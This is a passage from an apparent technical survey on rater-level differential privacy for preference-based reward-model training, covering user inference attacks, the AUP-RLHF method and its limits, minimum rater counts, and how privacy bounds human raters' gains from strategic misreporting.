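A cap with no noise limits a rater's influence but gives no differential privacy. If the analyst publishes an exact capped total, anyone who knows the other raters' contributions can subtract them and recover the remaining rater's capped contribution. That total has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under its neighbour, so no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. Training on a capped dataset without adding noise also gives no differential privacy guarantee, even if the model never repeats anything from its training data.

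Experiments can still show whether a cap makes a particular attack less successful. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could tell that someone's writing had been used for fine-tuning. The attacker has some of the person's writing, but not necessarily any of the training examples. For each document, the attacker compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to the text. A large average increase after fine-tuning suggests that the person's writing was used.

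Kandpal and colleagues measured their attack's success as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen participant a higher score than a randomly chosen non-participant, so guessing would achieve 50%. Against a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights, the attack achieved 88% on Enron emails, 66% on CC-News and 56% on Reddit comments. The Enron data came from only 136 people, half of whom had written at least 279 emails, while the Reddit data came from 5,194 people. But emails contain names and signatures that make their authors easier to recognise, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of contributing more.

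A more controlled experiment used artificial users whose documents all contained the same short phrase. On CC-News, the attack scored 77% when each user contributed 100 documents and close to 50% when each contributed five. Results on Reddit were similar. This is good evidence that heavy contributors were more exposed to this attack and that a low cap helped, at least for recognisable writers. Kandpal and colleagues caution that such limits are practical only with many users and plenty of data.

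Another defence, removing each news site's duplicate articles, reduced the score from 65.7% to 59.1%. Clipping gradients without adding noise had no effect, because the artificial users' gradients were about as long as everyone else's.

Example-level privacy reduced the attack's score on Enron from 88.1% to 67.9% at ε = 32 and to 64.7% at ε = 2, but it also made the model considerably worse. It didn't help when the attacker could accept only 1% false alarms, where the attack identified 4.4% of participants without privacy and between 8.8% and 10.3% with it. These percentages are consistent with 68 participants, in which case the attack would have identified three people without privacy and six or seven with it. Those numbers are too small to show that privacy made the attack easier.

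These were small models by current standards, although a version with 1.3 billion weights was about as vulnerable on CC-News. A later paper on the attack, *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026), also uses writing that was not in the training data. It combines scores from several documents into evidence about their common source, and calibrates that evidence on sources known not to have taken part.

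Preference labels give an attacker raters' choices instead of their prose. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) presents an attack that tests whether preference data was in the training set. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that such attacks look for an unusually strong preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. This can reveal whether a particular comparison was used, but identifying a rater would require combining evidence from many comparisons. An attacker would probably need some of the rater's other judgments and a recognisable pattern in them, such as a consistent preference for short answers.

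## Training a reward model on one averaged gradient per rater

A contribution cap limits a heavy rater's influence by discarding labels or giving them less weight. Averaging each rater's gradients can use all the labels. In theory, additional labels help because they make raters' averages more alike, so it takes less noise to hide any one rater's average. AUP-RLHF, the rater-level method that Zhang and colleagues compared with flipped labels, applies this idea to reward models. It has an advantage only if raters' averages are very close together, which they weren't in tests on emails and book summaries.

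### Why more labels can mean less noise

Suppose each of the 200 raters in the running example picks the longer response 60% of the time, independently on every comparison. A rater's observed share of longer picks varies around 60% with a standard deviation of √(0.24/m), where m is the number of labels. This standard deviation is 15 percentage points for ten labels, 7 for fifty and 2 for 500.

An analyst wants to publish the average share with a rater-level ε of 0.1. A rater's share could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%, so replacing one rater can move the average by up to 0.5 percentage points, and the analyst needs Laplace noise of scale 5 points. But with 500 labels per rater, almost all shares lie between 54% and 66%. If the analyst knew this range and replaced any share outside it with the nearest endpoint, replacing one rater could move the average by at most 0.06 points, and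 noise of scale 0.6 points would be enough.

The width of the range and the noise both shrink like 1/√m, but the range is hard to find without leaking data. Lévy and colleagues solved this problem for averages of vectors, such as gradients. Their 1/√m rate depends on this step, because with standard noise or group privacy the privacy error doesn't depend on m.

Training needs a new average at every step, and each one uses part of the privacy budget. With T steps, each gets a budget of roughly ε/√T, so earlier methods needed at least √T/ε people. Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, removed the factor of √T from this requirement, and AUP-RLHF uses their procedure.

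### One training step

AUP-RLHF takes a distance τ, which the developer chooses in advance, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random batch of b raters and average each rater's gradients.
2. For each rater in the batch, count how many of the b averages lie within τ of that rater's own. Take the mean of these counts, add noise and compare it with 4b/5. If it is lower, stop training for good.
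3. Count again, this time within 2τ. Drop raters whose count is below b/2 and keep those whose count is at least 2b/3. In between, keep each rater with a probability that rises evenly from 0 to 1.
4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise to every weight and update the model.

The gradual rule in the third step matters for privacy because, with a sharp cutoff, one rater's answers could push many others across the cutoff at once. One rater can change another's count by at most one, so under the gradual rule they can change the chance of keeping that other rater by at most 6/b.

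The check in the second step uses AboveThreshold, a standard technique that draws on its privacy budget only once, however many steps pass the check. This lets Asi and Liu train for longer without needing more people. As written, though, the check adds too little noise, because replacing one rater can change the mean count by almost 2 and the standard noise is set for a change of at most 1. The check has half the total budget, so the guarantee for the whole algorithm becomes 1.5ε unless the developer doubles the check's noise.

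In the last step, the noise on each weight has standard deviation

τσ · √(8 ln(e^ε · T/δ)) / b,

where σ is a noise multiplier that depends on the privacy budget. Person-wise DP-SGD clips each rater's average to length C and adds noise of σC/b. AUP-RLHF replaces C with τ, but it also multiplies the noise by the square root, partly because changing one rater can change which others stay in the batch. At ε = 3, δ = 0.00001 and 180 steps, this factor is about 12.6. AUP-RLHF therefore adds less noise than person-wise DP-SGD only if τ is less than about 8% of C.

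The guarantee covers all of a rater's labels and treats the prompts and responses as public. Zhang and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in one rater's labels, which includes the case where that rater misreports them.

### What the theory promises

For a linear reward model with d features, n raters and m labels each, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the weights. If the comparisons cover the features as evenly as possible, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

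d/√(mn) + d√d/(√m · n · ε).

They also prove that every rater-level private method has an error of at least order

d/√(mn) + √d/(√m · n · ε)

on some problem. The first term is sampling error, which is the same in both bounds. The second is the cost of privacy, where the bounds differ by a factor of d. With 1,000 features, the method could therefore be adding a thousand times as much error as necessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it to their assumption about how well the data cover the features.

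Part of the gap comes from an inconsistency in the lower bound. Its first term assumes that the feature vectors have bounded length, as the upper bound does. Its second term assumes only that each feature is bounded, which allows vectors √d times as long and makes the weights easier to learn. The paper doesn't correct this, but repeating the proof's argument with bounded length gives d/(√m · n · ε), which reduces the gap to √d, or about 32 for 1,000 features.

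In both bounds, the privacy term shrinks as m grows. The upper bound also extends to raters who rank K responses instead of two, with an extra factor of K².

The theorem assumes that all labels are independent and come from one shared set of preferences. It also requires full batches and on the order of (mn)² steps, which is about eight billion for 90,000 labels.

### Film reviews and Reddit summaries

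The experiments used far fewer steps. For a sentiment task, Zhang and colleagues trained models to write positive continuations of IMDb film reviews, using ten labels from each of 2,500 users. The summarization task used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with fifty labels from each of 1,800 users. For both tasks, they trained only the last layer of a small text classifier as the reward model, then used that model to train Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. They set ε to 3 or 8 and δ to 0.00001.

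In the sentiment task, a separate sentiment model scored the outputs. Models trained with AUP-RLHF scored higher than those trained with flipped labels, person-wise DP-SGD or the capped method when all had moved equally far from their starting points. LLaMA did better than Gemma at ε = 3, but its advantage was smaller at ε = 8, possibly because the settings needed more tuning.

In the summarization task, GPT-4 preferred the starting model to every private method at ε = 3. Raising ε to 8 increased AUP-RLHF's win rate on Gemma from 39% to 63%, but ε = 8 lets one rater's answers change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 3,000.

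The settings suggest another problem, that the published algorithm would usually stop early at ε = 3. Five passes over 1,800 raters in batches of fifty take 180 steps. If all fifty averages in a batch were identical, the mean count would be 50, against a threshold of 40. The noise on this count has scale 8/ε, or about 2.7, so even such a batch would fail the check about 1.2% of the time. Over 180 steps, and including the noise that the algorithm adds to the threshold, training would stop early in more than 80% of runs. At ε = 8, it would stop early in less than 1% of runs.

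Zhang and colleagues don't report whether any run stopped early. Early stopping could explain part of AUP-RLHF's poor result at ε = 3, but the other private methods, which have no check that can stop a run, also won less than half the time.

### Who the users were

The theory assumes raters whose labels come from the same distribution, so it matters how the experiments grouped labels into users, but neither the paper nor its appendix explains this. Zhang and colleagues describe IMDb as a set of positive and negative reviews and TL;DR as posts with titles, without mentioning raters for either. Every user also has the same number of labels, which would be unusual in real rating work.

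If labels were assigned to users at random, all the users would have the same preferences apart from chance, so their average gradients would become more alike as m grew. Such an experiment would show that the algorithm works when its main assumption holds, but not how it performs on people with different tastes.

The published noise levels for TL;DR raise a related question:

| Labels per user | AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | Person-wise DP-SGD, ε = 1 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 3 | Person-wise DP-SGD, ε = 3 |
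|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.366 | 1.101 | 0.139 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.586 | 1.284 | 0.175 | 0.809 |
| 20 | 1.051 | 1.631 | 0.246 | 0.928 |
| 50 | 2.429 | 2.402 | 0.461 | 1.182 |

AUP-RLHF's noise rises with the number of labels per user because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, they held the total number of labels fixed, so more labels per user meant fewer users. The theory predicts this increase, even though the result seems to contradict it. With m labels from each of n users and mn fixed, the error due to privacy grows like √m, because losing users increases the error more than gaining labels from each one reduces it.

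But this doesn't explain why AUP-RLHF loses its advantage. τ should shrink like 1/√m while C stays the same, so going from five labels per rater to fifty should cut the ratio of AUP-RLHF's noise to person-wise DP-SGD's by about two thirds. At ε = 1, the ratio instead rises from 0.33 to 1.01.

The low figures are also hard to explain. At ten labels and ε = 3, AUP-RLHF has 22% as much noise as person-wise DP-SGD. If both figures measure the noise on each weight with the same batch size, the noise formula implies that τ was less than 2% of C. Random assignment alone wouldn't make ten-label averages that similar. If C was close to the averages' typical length, the gradients of individual comparisons would have to be almost identical too. More likely, C was larger than person-wise DP-SGD needed, or τ was smaller than the real distance between the averages, in which case the check should have stopped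 training. The paper doesn't report C or τ.

### The same method on emails and book summaries

Chua and colleagues tested Asi and Liu's procedure on the Enron emails and book summaries from their fine-tuning experiments. They calculated the noise for different values of τ/C and found that the procedure added less than person-wise DP-SGD only when τ/C was below 0.1, which agrees with the formula's estimate of 0.08. When they measured how far apart people's average gradients were, they found that τ/C was around 1.

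At that ratio, setting τ to the measured distance requires at least ten times as much noise as person-wise DP-SGD, and setting τ lower makes the algorithm stop. Chua and colleagues conclude that assuming a single shared distribution may be too restrictive in practice.

Some simple geometry suggests that different tastes are only part of the reason. Suppose that all raters' average gradients share a common part of length M, and that each one also differs from it by a distance s in its own direction. In a model with many weights, these individual directions are nearly at right angles to each other and to the common part. Each average then has length √(M² + s²), and two averages are √2 · s apart. If the developer sets C to the typical length and τ to the typical distance, then

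τ/C = √2 · s / √(M² + s²).

A ratio of 1 means that M and s are equal. To bring the ratio down to 8%, M has to be almost 18 times s. If raters agree, s shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so reducing the ratio from 1 to 8% takes more than 300 times as many labels per rater.

The condition also becomes harder to meet during training, because the common part, the direction in which the raters' labels jointly push the model, shrinks towards zero as the model approaches the best fit. Mostly individual variation is left, and for that τ/C is about 1.4 however many labels each rater supplies. Person-wise DP-SGD then already gets the benefit of averaging through a smaller C.

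Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on text, while Zhang and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier on preference labels. Gradients may be more alike in the second case. Measuring τ/C for a reward model with labels from identified raters would settle this, but neither paper does so.

### Raters who disagree

Real differences in taste limit how close the averages can get. In the example of response length, suppose that raters' true preferences for the longer answer vary around 60% with a standard deviation of ten points. The spread of their observed shares would then be:

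| Labels per rater | Spread if raters agree | Spread if tastes vary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 12 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 10 points |

Going from 50 to 500 labels per rater cuts the spread by about two-thirds if raters agree, but by only about 15% if their tastes vary. More labels reduce chance variation but not disagreement, so τ can't usefully fall below the typical difference between raters. Lévy and colleagues make the general point that extra samples per person help most when everyone's data follow the same distribution and not at all when the distributions are arbitrary. The case for recruiting more raters instead holds at any level of disagreement.

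Disagreement between groups has a more abrupt effect. Suppose the batch contains all 200 raters, split into two camps whose average gradients are more than 2τ apart, with everyone within a camp close together. Ignoring the noise, training stops if the minority has 23 members or more, because the mean count falls below the threshold of 160. With a minority of 22 or fewer, training continues, but the third step drops the whole minority because each of its members is close to far fewer than half the raters.

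For example, 15 raters might choose the longer answer 20% of the time and the other 185 might choose it 60% of the time. The average across all raters is 57%, but if the algorithm drops the 15, the average rises to 60%. The minority's labels then have no direct effect on the model, even though those raters answered honestly. To keep both groups, the developer has to raise τ to at least the distance between them, which increases the noise in proportion.

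A bloc of raters with extreme answers loses its influence in the same way if it is small, but it can stop training altogether if it has 23 of the 200 raters.

Uneven contributions cause a different problem, because the published algorithm assumes that every rater supplies m labels. If one rater has five labels and another has 500, the first rater's average will typically be ten times as far from its expected value by chance. With a τ suited to heavy contributors, the algorithm would tend to drop the light ones. Drawing the same number of labels from everyone avoids this but leaves most of the heavy contributors' extra labels unused at each step. The 1,800-user experiment drew only ten of each user's fifty labels per step.

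### The minimum number of raters

More labels per rater can't make up for having too few raters. Ghazi and colleagues, who showed that log(1/δ)/ε people can be enough if each supplies enough samples, also proved that a private learner generally can't do with many fewer. Their lower bound applies to learning a yes-or-no rule that is right at least 75% of the time, with at least a 75% chance of success. If ε is below 1 and δ is below 0.1 · ε^1.1, the learner needs at least on the order of

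min(log(1/δ), D) / ε

people, however much data each supplies. Here D measures the complexity of the task. It is roughly the logarithm of how many candidate rules a list must contain to have a good chance of including one close to the truth. Simple tasks with a small D may therefore need fewer people.

Such a limit follows from the chain argument for group privacy. Suppose a developer has 40 raters and a rater-level ε of 0.1 that covers replacing one rater's data with another's. The true preferences follow one of several possible rules, which differ so much that no model is accurate for two of them. If rule A is true, the algorithm has to produce a model that is accurate for A at least 75% of the time, so it can produce models that are accurate for any of the other rules at most 25% of the time.

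Now replace the raters one at a time with people who follow rule B. After 40 replacements, the algorithm has to produce a model for B at least 75% of the time. Each replacement can multiply the probability of this outcome by at most e^0.1, so all 40 together can multiply it by at most e^4, or about 55. The algorithm must therefore have produced a model for B at least 1.4% of the time when A was true. The same holds for every other rule, and only 18 of them fit into the remaining 25%. (At δ = 0.00001, the δ terms barely change this.)

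A private algorithm with 40 raters can therefore distinguish at most 19 such rules. Five separate yes-or-no preferences give 32 possible rules if the model has to get all five right. The limit doesn't depend on the number of labels, because each link in the chain replaces everything a rater supplied. For 200 raters, the δ terms add up to more than 1, so the argument no longer gives a limit.

For sufficiently complex tasks at δ = 0.00001, the formula of Ghazi and colleagues gives about 115 raters at ε = 0.1 and 23 at ε = 0.5, ignoring constants. A pool of 40 would be too small at ε = 0.1 but possibly large enough at ε = 0.5. Lévy and colleagues prove that with n people the error stays at or above the order of e^(−εn), even if each person has infinitely many samples. For 40 people at ε = 0.1, this limit is about 2%, so it matters less here.

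Practical algorithms need more raters than these limits suggest. The gradient methods of Lévy and colleagues need a number of raters that grows with √d, where d is the number of trained weights. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) reduces the number of people needed to estimate one average from about √d/ε to about log(1/δ)/ε. With a million trained weights and ε = 1, again ignoring constants, the requirement falls from 1,000 people to about 12.

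The method that Zhang and colleagues adopted has a similar requirement with explicit constants. Asi and Liu prove their guarantee for at least

8 · (ln(T/γ) + ln(T/δ)) / ε

people, where γ is the chance that the averages in a given step are not close enough together. For 180 steps, δ = 0.00001 and a total failure probability of 5%, this comes to about 240/ε. Each batch would then need about 80 raters at ε = 3 and 30 at ε = 8. The batches of fifty in the experiments were large enough only for the second. If every step used the whole pool, 200 raters would meet the condition at an ε of about 1.2, and 40 raters only at an ε of about 6.

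## How much a bloc of raters can gain by misreporting

Rater-level privacy limits how far one person's labels can move a model, so it also limits what that person can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) gives a general form of this limit that also covers groups. At ε = 0.1 per rater, the limit is strong for one rater and weak for a bloc of ten. But privacy reduces the reward for honesty as much as the reward for lying, so it doesn't by itself give raters a reason to tell the truth.

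### From privacy to approximate truthfulness

Suppose each rater has a utility for every possible trained model, which is a score from 0 to 1 for how much they would like it. An algorithm is approximately truthful if misreporting cannot raise any rater's expected utility by more than a small stated amount, whatever the others report.

In Pai and Roth's version, an algorithm with a privacy guarantee of ε (and δ = 0) is 2ε-approximately truthful. For a coalition of k people, the bound on the gain from misreporting is 2kε, provided that kε is small. By group privacy, replacing k people's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Expected utility weights utilities by these probabilities, so it can grow by at most the same factor. Because expected utility can't exceed 1, the gain is at most e^(kε) − 1, which is below 2kε when kε is 1 or less.

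The developer doesn't need to know what raters want, because the proof works for any utility between 0 and 1. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes, assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average utility. The result still covers a rater who dislikes gambles if their utility values already reflect that dislike.

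*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a similar property for raters, whose utility depends on the trained language model. In that definition, a dishonest rater adopts false preferences before labeling, and these set the probabilities of the rater's answers, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The definition doesn't cover raters who look at their honest answers and flip some of them. The privacy result covers both kinds of misreporting because it holds for any replacement labels.

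### A tighter limit

The bound of 2kε is useless once kε reaches 0.5, because no gain can exceed 1. Applying the privacy guarantee in both directions gives a tighter bound.

Take any set of outcomes S. Let p be its probability when the bloc lies and q its probability when the bloc is honest, and write a for kε. Group privacy gives p ≤ e^a · q. Applied to the outcomes outside S, with the datasets swapped, it also gives 1 − q ≤ e^a · (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities yields

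1 + (p − q) ≤ e^a · (1 − (p − q)),

and therefore

p − q ≤ (e^a − 1)/(e^a + 1) = tanh(kε/2).

Expected utility is the average, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, of the probability that utility exceeds the threshold. Lying can raise each of these probabilities by at most tanh(kε/2), so it can raise expected utility by at most the same amount.

Randomized response reaches this limit exactly for a single label, because the probabilities of keeping and flipping a label, as Wu and colleagues define them, differ by tanh(ε/2). A rater who cares only about which answer the developer records can therefore gain this much by lying.

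A group can't quite reach tanh(kε/2) if each member's guarantee is ε. In a chain of k replacements, each step can multiply a probability by at most e^ε and divide its distance from 1 by at most the same factor. When k is even, the largest increase comes from using half the steps to reach ½ and half to go beyond it. The probability then rises from ½e^(−kε/2) to 1 − ½e^(−kε/2), a gain of 1 − e^(−kε/2).

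| kε | 2kε bound | tanh(kε/2) | 1 − e^(−kε/2), for an even number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 3 | no limit | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.987 | 0.92 |
| 8 | no limit | 0.999 | 0.98 |

In the running example, a rater with 500 labels and ε = 0.01 per comparison has kε = 5, so the tanh bound allows a gain of up to 0.987, almost the whole distance between the worst model and the best. With ε = 0.1 per rater, the bound is 0.05 for one rater and 0.46 for a bloc of ten.

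These worst cases occur only when the outcome is close. Suppose the developer will train the model to write long answers if the noisy count of longer picks exceeds some threshold. A rater who prefers the longer answer in 300 of 500 comparisons can raise the count by 200 by choosing it every time. With the comparison-level noise of scale 100, this raises the chance of long answers from 18% to 82% if the honest count is 100 below the threshold. If the honest count is 2,000 below the threshold, misreporting has practically no effect. With the rater-level noise of scale 5,000, the same misreporting never raises the chance by more than two percentage points.

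### Budgets of 3 and 8

Private training experiments often use privacy budgets much larger than 0.1. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set ε to 3 or 8 per rater. Judging by ε alone, one rater could gain up to 0.91 at ε = 3 or 0.999 at ε = 8, so these budgets give almost no protection against strategic labeling.

For methods that add Gaussian noise, ε is an unnecessarily pessimistic guide. It has to cover rare outcomes whose probabilities differ greatly between two datasets, but these contribute little to expected utility. In terms of μ, the ratio used earlier to describe such noise, the largest possible gain is

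2Φ(μ/2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This applies directly to person-wise DP-SGD when every rater takes part in every step. At δ = 0.00001, it gives:

| Stated ε | Limit from ε alone | Gaussian limit, if ε covers misreporting | Gaussian limit, if ε covers only leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The last column doubles μ to allow for reversed gradients. A developer who reports ε = 3 may therefore be offering a real incentive guarantee, but confirming it requires a separate calculation. AUP-RLHF would need its own calculation because it also filters raters and can stop training early.

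If each rater has μ = 0.1, the limit is 0.04 for one rater, 0.38 for a bloc of ten and 0.87 for a bloc of thirty.

A positive δ changes the general bound very little. It adds 2δₖ/(e^(kε) + 1) to the gain, where δₖ is the group's δ term. That term grows exponentially with k, but so does the denominator. Substituting the formula for δₖ gives a total of

tanh(kε/2) · (1 + 2δ/(e^ε − 1)).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit for a bloc of ten rises from 0.4621 to 0.4622. In the comparison-level case, where group privacy multiplies δ by about 14,700 for one rater, the limit still rises only from 0.987 to 0.989. A large group δ matters more when a rare outcome would be disastrous, because a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is.

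### Bloc size and multiple accounts

The developer has to choose ε without knowing how many raters will work together. To limit a bloc of ten to a gain of 0.05, the rater-level ε must be 0.01. In the counting example, this requires noise of scale 50,000, half the total number of labels.

One person with ten accounts can gain at least as much as ten people with one account each, and doesn't have to persuade others or trust them to follow the plan. At ε = 0.1 per account, this person's gain is limited to 0.46, although the developer may believe the limit is 0.05.

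That comparison assumes the ten accounts exist whether or not their owner lies. Opening nine extra accounts also adds data, and a guarantee that covers only replacing data doesn't apply to that. Under add-or-remove adjacency, a replacement counts as two steps (a removal and an addition), so nine additions and one replacement make eleven. At ε = 0.1 per step, the limit is 0.50.

Splitting the same labels across several accounts can increase a person's influence under some algorithms but not others. If a person divides 500 labels among ten accounts, the largest change they can make to a plain count is still 500. Person-wise DP-SGD, however, clips each account's average gradient separately, so the ten accounts can together shift the sum by up to ten times as much as one. A cap on labels per account has the same weakness because it also applies to each account separately.

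Checking identities before hiring raters would directly address the problem of one person holding several accounts. Adding noise to guard against unknown duplicates would make the model worse for everyone, and the developer would still have to guess the largest number of accounts one person might hold.

### Side payments and choice of prompts

The bound also assumes that a rater's utility depends only on the trained model. If members of a bloc pay each other, the bound still holds for the bloc as a whole, because payments only move utility from one member to another. McSherry and Talwar cover this case by applying the group bound to the sum of the members' utilities. Ten raters with a rater-level ε of 0.1 can gain at most 0.46 each on average, or 4.6 in total, but one of them could receive more than 0.46 if the other nine hand over their gains.

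Outside payments matter more. Suppose a company would earn $1 million if the model recommended its product. Recruiting one rater could increase its expected earnings by up to $50,000, and recruiting ten by up to about $460,000. In the worst case, it could therefore afford to pay each of the ten up to $46,000, which may be far more than they earn from labeling. The limit on what raters gain from the model does not predict whether they will accept.

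Whether the bound covers a payment depends on what the payment is based on. If the company pays a bonus only when the finished model recommends its product, the payment depends on the model, so the bound still applies once the rater's utility includes the money. If the company pays a fixed amount for each false label, the payment depends on the label itself, and privacy doesn't limit it. The company may need proof of the labels, though. If it sees only the model and ε is 0.1 per rater, its best test for whether one rater submitted the false labels does little better than guessing. A screenshot from the rater would provide that proof.

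Label privacy also requires that raters can't choose the prompts. When people compare answers to their own questions, a strategic rater can write a thousand questions about one product, and label privacy doesn't limit the effect of that choice. Raters who can skip assigned prompts also have some control over which comparisons enter the dataset. To cover these strategies, the privacy unit has to include the prompts as well as the labels.

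### Repeated training rounds

Developers often collect labels, train a model, and then ask the same raters to compare the new model's answers. McSherry and Talwar add the privacy budgets of the separate rounds to get the guarantee for the whole sequence. Ten rounds at ε = 0.1 give one rater a total of 1, so the limit on their gain rises from 0.05 to 0.46. A bloc of ten raters has a total of 10 over the same rounds, so there is practically no limit on its gain.

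The increase is slower with Gaussian noise, because μ grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With μ = 0.1 per round, ten rounds raise the limit from 0.04 to 0.13 for a single rater and from 0.38 to 0.89 for a bloc of ten.

Privacy weakens in a predictable way when a developer combines private mechanisms. Pai and Roth contrast this with exactly truthful mechanisms, in which nobody can ever gain by lying, but which may lose that property when combined. A rater might accept a worse result in the first round by answering falsely in order to influence the second.

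Adding up the privacy budgets works only if earlier labels affect later rounds through private outputs alone. *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, which studies auctions where the same buyers return, uses an earlier method that keeps a differentially private internal record between rounds. In preference learning, the equivalent would be to carry forward only the private reward model. If the developer instead uses the raw labels to decide whom to invite back, raters may answer strategically to keep their jobs, and the model's privacy guarantee doesn't limit what they gain.

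### When every answer is nearly optimal

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that privacy makes every possible report nearly optimal, not only the true one. The proof above would hold even if neither dataset were honest. At ε = 0.1, a rater who spends an hour reading the answers carefully, instead of clicking at random, can expect to improve the model by at most 0.05 by their own standards, which may be worth less to them than the hour.

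Lying can also be strictly better than telling the truth. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, shows this with a location problem. Two people live at points 0 and 2/3 on a street of length 1, and each wants a new facility as close as possible. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism picks the location at random, giving exponentially higher probability to locations with a smaller total distance to the two reported homes.

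If the second person falsely claims to live at 1, every location has the same total distance, so the algorithm chooses uniformly along the whole street. The facility is then 0.278 from their real home on average. If they tell the truth, locations beyond 2/3 become less likely because they are further from both homes. Some of those locations are close to the second person, so with a weight of e^(−total distance), the second person's average distance rises to 0.284.

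Privacy keeps the gain tiny, but some gain exists at every privacy level. It comes from exaggeration, which raters can also use. A rater who likes moderately long answers might get answers closer to their preferred length by always choosing the longest.

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, add that people may lie to protect their privacy. If raters gain almost no benefit from honesty, even a slight worry about what the model reveals could outweigh that benefit.

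One response is that small incentives rarely change behaviour. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, argue that telling the truth is simple, while finding a profitable lie takes effort and may cause guilt. This argument is plausible for someone reporting their age but less convincing for raters, because comparing two long answers honestly takes more work than clicking at random.

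### Giving raters a reason to be honest

Pai and Roth describe a way to make truthful reporting better than lying without giving up privacy. Suppose a person's utility depends on both the outcome and their own report, and that the true report is best for them whatever the outcome. Lying then directly lowers their utility and can bring only a small benefit through the outcome. In an auction, for example, the seller can make bids binding, so someone who bids too high may have to pay more than the item is worth to them.

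A developer could penalize misreporting by checking some answers and reducing raters' pay for false ones. Honesty is strictly best for a rater if the average penalty for a false set of labels exceeds tanh(ε/2) of the rater's utility range. At ε = 0.1, that threshold is about 0.05. Stronger privacy, meaning a smaller ε, reduces the penalty needed.

False preferences are hard to recognise. Leung and Lui propose verifying a small number of people, but they describe this as realistic for objectively checkable facts, such as income or address. A developer can check whether a rater chose the answer with the correct sum, but not whether the rater preferred the warmer of two condolence letters. Paying raters for agreeing with others would reward them for guessing the majority view and could punish honest minorities.

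Nissim and colleagues build a penalty for lying into their mechanism. With high probability, it makes a private choice based on everyone's reports. With a small probability q, it chooses the outcome without using the reports, but then restricts each person to the option that their own report implies they would like best. They call this second part the commitment mechanism.

In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes. Usually it chooses the pair privately, favouring pairs that people like more, and everyone attends their favourite of the two. Occasionally it picks the pair at random and assigns each person to the programme they ranked higher. Someone who gave a false ranking may then end up in the programme they like less.

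Let γ be the smallest loss that any lie can cause under the random outcome that best exposes it, and let r be the smallest probability of such an outcome. The combined mechanism is exactly truthful if

q · r · γ ≥ 2ε.

If a person's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the government picks each pair with equal probability, both γ and r are 1/3. At ε = 0.01, the government must then choose at random 18% of the time. Using the tanh bound in place of 2ε reduces this to about 4%. Nissim and colleagues can let both ε and q shrink as the population grows, and the shortfall from the best outcome falls in proportion to √(ln n/n) for n people.

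The same approach would require a developer to control which model each rater uses afterwards. This might work for customers whose ratings personalise their own assistant, but contractors who never use the model would lose nothing by lying. The approach also gives up privacy because, as Xiao points out, the option forced on a person reveals what they reported.

In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012), Huang and Kannan add payments that make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while keeping it private. A developer already pays raters, so payments are less of an obstacle here than in an election. But according to Xiao, the mechanism isn't necessarily efficient to compute, and it requires people to report how much they value each outcome. A set of comparisons doesn't reveal how much money a rater would give up for a better model.

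### Exact truthfulness with privacy

Xiao avoids the problem by starting with a mechanism that is already exactly truthful and making it private. The method suits problems with a small number of types, meaning possible reports. It works as follows:

1. Count how many people report each type.
2. Draw random noise for each count. If any of the noise values exceeds a limit τ in size, set them all to zero.
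3. Add the noise to the counts, and then add τ to every count so that none is negative.
4. Run the original mechanism on the new counts.

For any fixed noise values, the private version runs the original mechanism on a larger group that includes some fictitious people. Nobody can gain by lying to the original mechanism, so nobody can gain by lying to the private version either. Xiao warns that the more obvious approach of adding noise and replacing negative counts with zero doesn't preserve truthfulness.

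The method works reasonably well with 200 raters and one yes-or-no question. If the original mechanism is majority voting and the noise parameter is 0.1, which gives a privacy guarantee of 0.2, the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of about 20 votes. When the raters split 60% to 40%, the lead is 40 votes, and the private result matches the true majority about 97% of the time.

With ten questions there are 1,024 possible sets of answers. At the same noise level and δ = 0.00001, τ is about 185, so the mechanism adds nearly 190,000 fictitious raters to the 200 real ones. The noise in the lead on each question has a standard deviation of about 450 votes, more than the number of raters. Treating each question separately would need less noise, but a rater's answers to different questions all affect the same reward model. Ordinary reward-model training also isn't exactly truthful, so there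 is no exact truthfulness for Xiao's method to preserve.

People who value privacy for its own sake may misreport even when a mechanism is exactly truthful. In one of Xiao's examples, a mechanism chooses where to build a facility and also publishes noisy counts of where people live. It is both private and truthful in the usual sense. But in some situations a person's report has an exponentially small effect on the location, while the published counts reveal a noticeable amount about them. They can then hide their real home by claiming to live at a fixed address, and lose almost nothing from the change in location.

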